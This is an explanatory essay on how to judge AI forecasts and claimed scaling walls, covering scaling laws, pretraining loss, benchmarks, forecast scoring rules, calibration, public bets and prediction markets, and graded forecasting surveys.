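# Evaluating AI forecasts: past scaling walls, how they turned out, and which indicators move first

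## What AI forecasts claim and what a scaling wall is

An AI forecast is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, by when, or with what effect. Much of the argument over these forecasts is about scaling, which means improving AI models by increasing computing power, data and model size. A scaling wall is a claimed point at which more scaling stops being possible or stops helping. Critics and investors have announced several walls since 2022, while others have predicted that progress would speed up sharply.

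In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the field, published an article titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Marcus (2025) renewed the case in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, arguing that about half a trillion dollars had gone into the mistaken premise that more data and chips would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence. The same article quotes Elon Musk's 2024 projection that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that an avalanche of advances in one stage of training was conceivable as soon as 2027.

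These predictions are about different things. Musk compared AI with a person, Pachocki wrote about the pace of research, and Marcus doubted that a strategy would reach its goal. Checking any of them requires knowing something about how developers build a model and what they can measure along the way.

### How developers build and measure a model

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first training stage, the network processes a very large body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability.

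Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For transformers, the standard design, a good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-4, released less than three years later, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 70 times more. The group considers compute the best available predictor of broad capability.

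Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Researchers average this over a large held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4, as if the model were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

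Loss does not capture what happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for successful outputs such as correct answers or working code. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, come largely from this stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on RL. The OpenAI post also acknowledges that written-out reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity.

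To measure capability more directly, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One called MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, its scores no longer tell them apart, which researchers call saturation. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the harder test that follows do not line up with the old ones, so they cannot be joined into a long trend line. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, thought it had become difficult to create a durable benchmark. Two common remedies are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon. The index is a single scale that Epoch AI builds by linking many benchmarks statistically. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes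 with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%.

Raw compute also understates progress, because methods improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for these improvements. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the operations, a run of the same size counts as three times as much compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Newer data brought a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency, and newer model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Because the training datasets differed, they had to judge the models on easy benchmarks. Their largest runs also used only 10^19 FLOP, about one two-millionth of the estimate for GPT-4, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold for the largest models.

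### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a regular way. The relation, a scaling law, has the form

L = E + A/C^a

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the floor. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be surprised, and no amount of compute removes that part. A and a are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The term A/C^a is the reducible loss, the part that scaling can still remove.

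Take a = 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.891, a cut of about 11%. With an illustrative floor of 1.69 and a reducible loss of 1 at the start, the law gives these values:

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 2.690 | |
| 10× | 0.891 | 2.581 | 0.109 |
| 100× | 0.794 | 2.484 | 0.097 |
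| 1,000× | 0.708 | 2.398 | 0.086 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by less. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million. The scaling law predicts these steeply diminishing returns, so a model that cost ten times more than its predecessor and improved only a little is not evidence of a wall. A loss clearly above the curve would be evidence if the run had no ordinary fault. For example, a tenfold step might remove 3% of the reducible loss when the fit predicted 11%.

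Progress per year can be steady despite poor returns per operation, provided that compute grows exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, with a = 0.05, the reducible loss shrinks by about 8% a year. If developers stopped increasing their compute budgets, this source of progress would end even though the scaling law still held.

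### Kaplan's law and the Chinchilla correction

Marcus traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law with model size, data and compute, with an exponent of 0.050 for compute. They fitted the compute trend without a floor term because they had seen no sign that their models were near a floor, though they noted that the trend must flatten eventually and that power laws bring diminishing returns.

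"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model (N ∝ C^0.73) and little into more training text (D ∝ C^0.27). With ten times the compute, a developer would use more than five times the parameters but less than twice the tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's lab DeepMind, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

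Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the small size of the 2020 models and partly to the schedule on which a training program gradually shrinks its adjustments to the parameters during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every model. A model halfway through a long schedule performs worse than one that has finished a short schedule on the same amount of text, so training on less data seemed less effective than it was. This helped bias the fit towards bigger models.

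Their own fit separates the two shortages:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

To test it, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter). The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, including 0.05 from limited size and 0.25 from limited data. Chinchilla's loss is 1.94, including 0.08 from limited size and 0.16 from limited data. Gopher had far too little text for its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

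The correction increased effective compute, since developers could get a better model from the chips they already had. It also increased the need for text relative to parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need some 21 trillion tokens, and the supply of text became a candidate for the next wall. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies, though. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which higher-quality data called for fewer tokens per parameter. The exponent also depends on the fit. With a floor in the formula, the Chinchilla constants imply an exponent a of roughly 0.15, so tenfold compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. This figure is not directly comparable with the 11% from Kaplan's exponent, because Kaplan's formula has no floor and so treats the whole loss as reducible.

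The 2020 paper also contained a wall prediction. Under its budget rule, data grew so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss that much data could support. The two curves crossed at around 10^4 petaflop-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformer language models might reach their maximal performance there. They gave the figure an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. GPT-4's estimated compute is more than twenty times higher. The conflict between the curves nearly disappears under the Chinchilla rule, because data then grows as C^0.5, and at that rate the 2020 paper's own data law lets loss fall almost as fast as its compute law predicts.

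### The chain from spending to public notice

Spending pays for the chips and data centers that training runs need. Training lowers a model's loss, and lower loss, combined with reinforcement learning, makes the model more capable. Greater capability leads to use and, in time, to public notice. People who announce a scaling wall are claiming that one of these steps fails, often without specifying which one.

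Marcus makes at least three such claims in a single article. He argues that predicting words is not comprehension, which would be a break between loss and capability. He also calls scaling laws mere observations that might not last, which is a claim about the link between training and loss. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made the same point. Finally, Marcus expects many AI companies never to earn back their investments, which would break the chain at spending. Each claim could be true even if the others were false, and each requires different evidence. For example, loss curves can test the claim about scaling laws but not the one about comprehension.

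Press reports can make a wall's location even less clear. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, collected reports that the leading labs were disappointed with recent large training runs. According to these reports, the runs fell short of "internal expectations" and raised "quality" less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had. Readers can't tell from this wording whether loss missed its predicted curve or followed it without bringing the abilities the labs had hoped for.

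Researchers understand the step from loss to capability least well. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Ability may improve less or more than a drop in loss suggests, and even near the lowest achievable loss, a small drop may come with a large jump in ability.

A model can do well on tests but less well on real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Notes* that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that abilities on real tasks fall well short of benchmark trends, and that the gap is growing. Such a gap may delay the effects of AI while capability keeps rising.

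Public attention to AI can come earlier or later than widespread use. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how Wall Street investors became obsessed with METR's time-horizon chart. In that case, a measurement of capability reached the public directly, without depending on widespread use. A mismatch between AI progress and public attention does not limit AI, but it misleads anyone who forecasts from headlines.

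### Five ways a wall claim can end

A wall claim, once it names a link and preferably a date, can have one of five outcomes.

- **False from the start.** The supposed limit never existed, and the method the critic doubted went on to do what the critic had ruled out. Karnofsky notes that many prominent claims about tasks that only humans can do met a quick end of this sort.
- **Real but bypassed.** The old route did stall, and developers found another. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures this way: loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later training stages and reasoning carried capability upward. A forecaster can be right about the mechanism here and wrong about the consequence. The outcome is also hard to tell from a false claim, because developers seldom keep pushing a stalled method just to find out whether it would have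 recovered.
- **Real but later than predicted.** The limit exists and eventually binds, after the announced date. The floor E guarantees that loss must level off sometime, so a prediction of that levelling-off can fail only on its timing.
- **An artefact of measurement.** The instrument produced the apparent limit. A saturated benchmark shows a plateau whatever the models can do, and the crossing point of 2020 owed much to a training schedule. The choice of instrument can decide the verdict: in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration, although other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived.
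- **Still standing.** The limit binds as predicted, or its date has not yet come and nothing so far contradicts it. A claim without a date or a measurable quantity can stay in this class indefinitely, and its survival then counts for little.

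## How to score a confident prediction

To score a prediction, a reader has to know in advance which results would count for or against it. Many well-known statements about AI don't meet this standard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told The Guardian that "there is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", as Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. The warning may be sensible, but readers can't score it because it is consistent with progress either stalling or continuing.

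### From a bold sentence to a gradable forecast

To score Bengio's sentence, we first have to define what event would count as a wall. It could be a break at any step from spending to capability. Suppose it means that the best models' abilities improve much more slowly than before.

"Much more slowly" then needs a measure and a threshold. It could mean a yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index of less than half the average for 2024 and 2025. Most of the difficulty at this step comes from adjectives. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes researcher Will Brown's prediction that within a year there would be "at least 5 serious players in the west releasing great open models". The prediction has a count and a deadline, but two people with the same list of releases could disagree about which players were serious and which models were great.

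The date is the easiest part of scoring a prediction, but it doesn't help much alone. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus disputes Elon Musk's projection of AI smarter than any single human, which had a date but no test of "smarter".

Someone other than the forecaster also has to decide the result, using data agreed beforehand. Early in 2025, Marcus's *Five ways in which the last 3 months* declared his own 2022 article on deep learning's wall vindicated, while acknowledging that many famous people in the field had ridiculed it. The consultancy Forrester did somewhat better, because it published its criteria for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in August 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But Forrester still judged the result itself, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which found that the model had met the lowest of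 Forrester's four stages.

The forecast also needs a probability, because "probably" and "a clear possibility" can each cover a wide range of odds. Some percentages are not probabilities. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the field as "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI, which is an estimate of progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, mentions that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected its model Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. That figure is the share of staff who expected the discovery, which can differ from the probability they gave it. If every employee had put the chance at 60%, the share would have been 100%.

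The last thing to check is the forecast's conditions. "Absent a deliberate slowdown" is a fair condition, since a person who understands the technology may not know what governments will do. But the forecast has to say what counts as a slowdown, and if one happens, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong. "If trends continue" is a poor condition, because whether they will continue is usually what is in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) uses both conditions in *AI #195*, writing that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year.

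With everything filled in, Bengio's warning could become: "There is a 15% chance that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in 2027 by less than half its average yearly gain over 2024 and 2025, going by the figures Epoch AI publishes on January 31, 2028, unless a law or an agreement among the leading labs limits the size of training runs for three months or more." The 15% is only an illustration, as Bengio gave no number. The rewording also loses part of his warning, because it would not count a wall that appeared in real work but not in benchmark scores.

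People who bet on a prediction have to go through the same steps. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), defines a crash as at least two of three events by the end of 2026: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. A slump in share prices would not count. Remmelt loses $5,000 if there is no crash and wins $25,000 if there is one, so the bet breaks even at a probability of 5/(5 + 25), or 16.7%. Presumably Remmelt thought a crash was more likely than that and Marcus thought it was less likely, but neither had to say by how much.

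### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Two formulas turn a probability and a result into a score, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is also the formula for the pretraining loss on a single token.

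If a forecaster gives a 90% probability to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The logarithmic score is −ln(0.1), or 2.30, because the forecaster gave a 10% probability to the event not happening.

| Stated probability | Brier if it fails | Log if it fails | Brier if it happens | Log if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
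| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, the penalty for a failed 90% forecast is more than three times that for a failed 50% forecast. The two penalties diverge near certainty. A failed 99% forecast scores 0.98 on the Brier rule and 4.61 on the logarithmic rule. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite, so after one such failure a forecaster's average logarithmic score stays infinite, however good the later forecasts are. People do make forecasts with this much certainty. R&D World quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, putting the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at "0%".

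Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains a prediction precise enough to score. Its author was 80% confident that by the end of the year AI would not play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only a generic program connecting the model to the game. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and the author judged that the prediction already appeared false. If it is false, the penalty is 0.64 under the Brier rule and 1.61 under the logarithmic rule. That is a bad score for one question, but predictions made with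 80% confidence should be wrong a fifth of the time.

### Calibration, baselines and small samples

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular event, and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster gives 20 of the events a 90% chance, and 18 of them happen. The same forecaster gives the other 80 a 15% chance, and 12 of them happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

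The flat 30% forecast is the baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should be able to beat. Skill is usually measured as one minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's, which here is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or 0.43. Zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline. For AI, a sensible baseline is often that last year's rate of improvement will continue. A prediction that next year's models will beat this year's gets a good raw score but a skill score near zero, because the baseline already predicts improvement.

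Luck also affects scores. Someone who answers five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get at least four right 19% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of five independent events will see two or more of them fail 26% of the time. Five questions are therefore too few to reliably distinguish an expert from someone guessing. Even over 100 such events, the share that comes true typically differs from 80% by about four percentage points.

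A small sample of predictions is even less informative when it isn't representative. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five predictions by August 2026, and one had come true. But it collects the loudest public predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most, so its 20% hit rate doesn't reveal much about AI forecasts in general.

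### Comparing two forecasters

Bayes' rule can be used to compare two people who disagreed. Suppose an optimist gave an outcome a 60% chance, a sceptic gave it 10%, and it happened. The evidence favors the optimist by 0.6/0.1, or 6 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should now be about 86% confident that the optimist has the more accurate view. A reader who had favored the sceptic 4 to 1 should now favor the optimist 6 to 4, which is 60% confidence. If the outcome had not happened, the evidence would have favored the sceptic by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1.

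Suppose three outcomes each have this same pair of forecasts, and all three happen. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 to 1 in the optimist's favour, which is very strong evidence. If one cause drives all three, both forecasters would expect the other two after seeing the first. Say the optimist would then give each remaining outcome 98% and the sceptic 95%. The total is 6 × (0.98/0.95)², or about 6.4 to 1, so the second and third outcomes add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

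Benchmarks usually belong to the second case. A single new model or training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science within the same week, so a commentator who lists ten broken records may be describing one event. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerns a bet that at most one of a list of milestones would occur by the end of 2025. The list included a mathematics dataset, a set of programming problems and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and better reasoning would help with all three. It also included a robot that could reliably wash dishes and a car that made very few mistakes, which depend on more than reasoning. A dishwashing robot would therefore have added more evidence than another mathematics score.

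Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk, also disagreed about the Olympiad. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard in 2025. Although both had thought this unlikely, the result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by only a little more than 2 to 1.

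### The Manifold market on a wall

On the website Manifold, people trade play money on questions, and a question's price serves as the crowd's probability. The market *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* resolves yes if, at the end of 2026, deep learning seems to have hit a wall by the end of 2025. Hitting a wall means that the advance of underlying capabilities "has slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021-2023". Economic effects don't count. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz created the market and will judge it by consensus opinion, and by polling if necessary.

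This definition is better than the word "wall" alone because it has a date, a judge and a period for comparison. Traders still argued about it. One asked whether steady gains at much higher cost would count as a wall. Another called that ordinary diminishing returns, and a third replied that the written definition covers slower improvement, whatever "wall" normally means. They were arguing over "greatly", which the definition doesn't quantify. The market also depends on what people will think at the end of 2026, so it measures public opinion about the models at least as much as the models themselves.

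In September 2024, the market's probability of a yes was 23%. The market is due to resolve after the end of 2026, and a yes now looks very unlikely, since Mowshowitz wrote on November 19, 2026 that AI capabilities "are advancing scary fast".

A smaller Manifold market, *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, asks about the years 2023 to 2025 and stood at 21% in December 2025. Its written rule reverses what the title implies, resolving "No" if the best model of 2026 shows no significant progress over the best of 2025, and "Yes" otherwise. Traders who went by the title and traders who went by the rule would have bet in opposite directions on the same belief, so the 21% has no clear meaning.

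### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Gary Marcus made on December 30, 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, making a Nobel-caliber discovery, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

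The terms settle many possible disputes in advance. The tasks can't be split among ten separate systems, and each should take no more than roughly $1 million in compute and ten person-weeks of effort. After a mathematician objected to the proof task, the two sides narrowed it to 20 papers from different fields that rely on results already in formal libraries, and required success on all 20. A panel that both sides accept will have broad discretion to decide any remaining disputes.

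Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would break even with a 91% chance of winning (20/22). But both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only determines who picks the charity. The odds are better understood as Brundage's public statement of confidence than as a betting price, and the terms include a warning against inferring Marcus's beliefs from them.

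Getting eight out of ten tasks right is harder than it sounds, because Brundage can win with at most two failures. As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, this means AI must succeed at one or more of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. If it succeeds at only one, it must also complete all seven of the other tasks. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, but that objection is about the label and doesn't make the bet any harder to judge.

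The bet is open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. In September 2026, Marcus thought GPT-6 Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, as Diario TI reports in *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and he gave this view before some of the strongest evidence for the other side appeared. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery and whether Alpöge's part counts as "little or no human involvement". Still, Brundage needs AI to do at least one of three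 tasks, and discovery now looks the closest.

### Weighing a forecaster's incentives

On September 6, 2026, Huang announced that AGI had arrived with Astra, a model trained on Nvidia's chips. He had declared AGI twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and TechSpot implied that he did in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang's obvious incentive doesn't make his statement false. Marcus had a better objection, which Forrester quotes, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and this would be just as damaging if Huang had nothing to sell.

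Bayes' rule shows how a motive changes the weight of a person's statement. The weight depends on how likely the person would be to make the statement if it were true, compared with if it were false. Suppose a chip seller would announce AGI with a probability of 90% if it had arrived and 60% if it hadn't. The announcement then favors arrival by only 1.5 to 1. Suppose a longtime critic would concede it with a probability of 30% if it had arrived and 3% if it hadn't. The concession then favors arrival by 10 to 1. A strong motive pushes the ratio towards 1, where the statement is no evidence either way. But a motive doesn't weaken evidence that others can check. For example, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) gives ARC Prize's results for Astra, which Huang's interests don't affect. On a test built on unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with the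 standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

Everyone in the debate over scaling has something at stake. During the argument about a wall in November 2024, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* noted that executives at AI labs wanted investors to believe AGI was near, because their companies were losing money. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to co-found a rival, said then that gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. His company had far less money than its competitors, so it stood to benefit if spending mattered less. But he had also been perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, and the admission went against that reputation. Investors gain when others come to share their forecast, whether they hold shares or have bet on a crash. Critics have reputations, books and newsletters that depend on having been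 right.

Motives are also easy to misjudge. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten once believed that people forecast AGI too early because they hoped to live to see it, but later decided that the bias ran the other way. The commenter found that adjusting for guessed motives, instead of looking at statements and track records, was easy to justify but "actively misleading".

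## How AI forecasters have done so far

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, meant to encourage accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

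By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Four of the results concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
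| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so by Bayes' rule it favors the experts by about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, which is too high because the results share a cause and so aren't independent.

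Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups could also be too optimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change helps accuracy on questions like these, but it hurt accuracy on AI benchmarks.

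The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so these short-run scores don't show whose long-run warnings to trust. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

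### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. It received 421 responses, and Epoch AI published the results. The respondents were far from representative of the public, or even of AI researchers. Most came through X and the site's newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

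| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
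| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
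| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk rating from low to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating from medium to high | Medium | 40% chance | Void, as OpenAI dropped the category |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except those for Cybench. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. But this is limited evidence of calibration, because there were only five outcomes, and all the ranges for a benchmark were checked against the same one.

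The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right.

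The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. On the three risk ratings that OpenAI raised, the median probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Many participants doubted that models could design new biological threats, but overlooked that a model could also reach the high rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

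On revenue, only 58% of participants' 80% ranges contained the true figure. This was partly because the starting value of $4.7 billion was out of date, as it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion. Overall, the group expected unusually rapid progress, and its forecasts were about right on capability, far too low on use and too high on public attention.

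AI Digest has also run a survey for 2026, which cannot be fully graded until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. The next month, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that began in mid-2025 and is to last three years, should eventually give a much better record. Each month it puts new questions to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the great majority of the early forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about.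 The experts also disagreed widely. Differences between them accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, but a few have already gone the same way as the tournament's AI questions.

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report a median expert estimate of 60% by 2040. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. This is consistent with the 60% forecast, but it presumably happened sooner than the experts expected. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply only about 7% by the end of 2026. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve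 a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, though that question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

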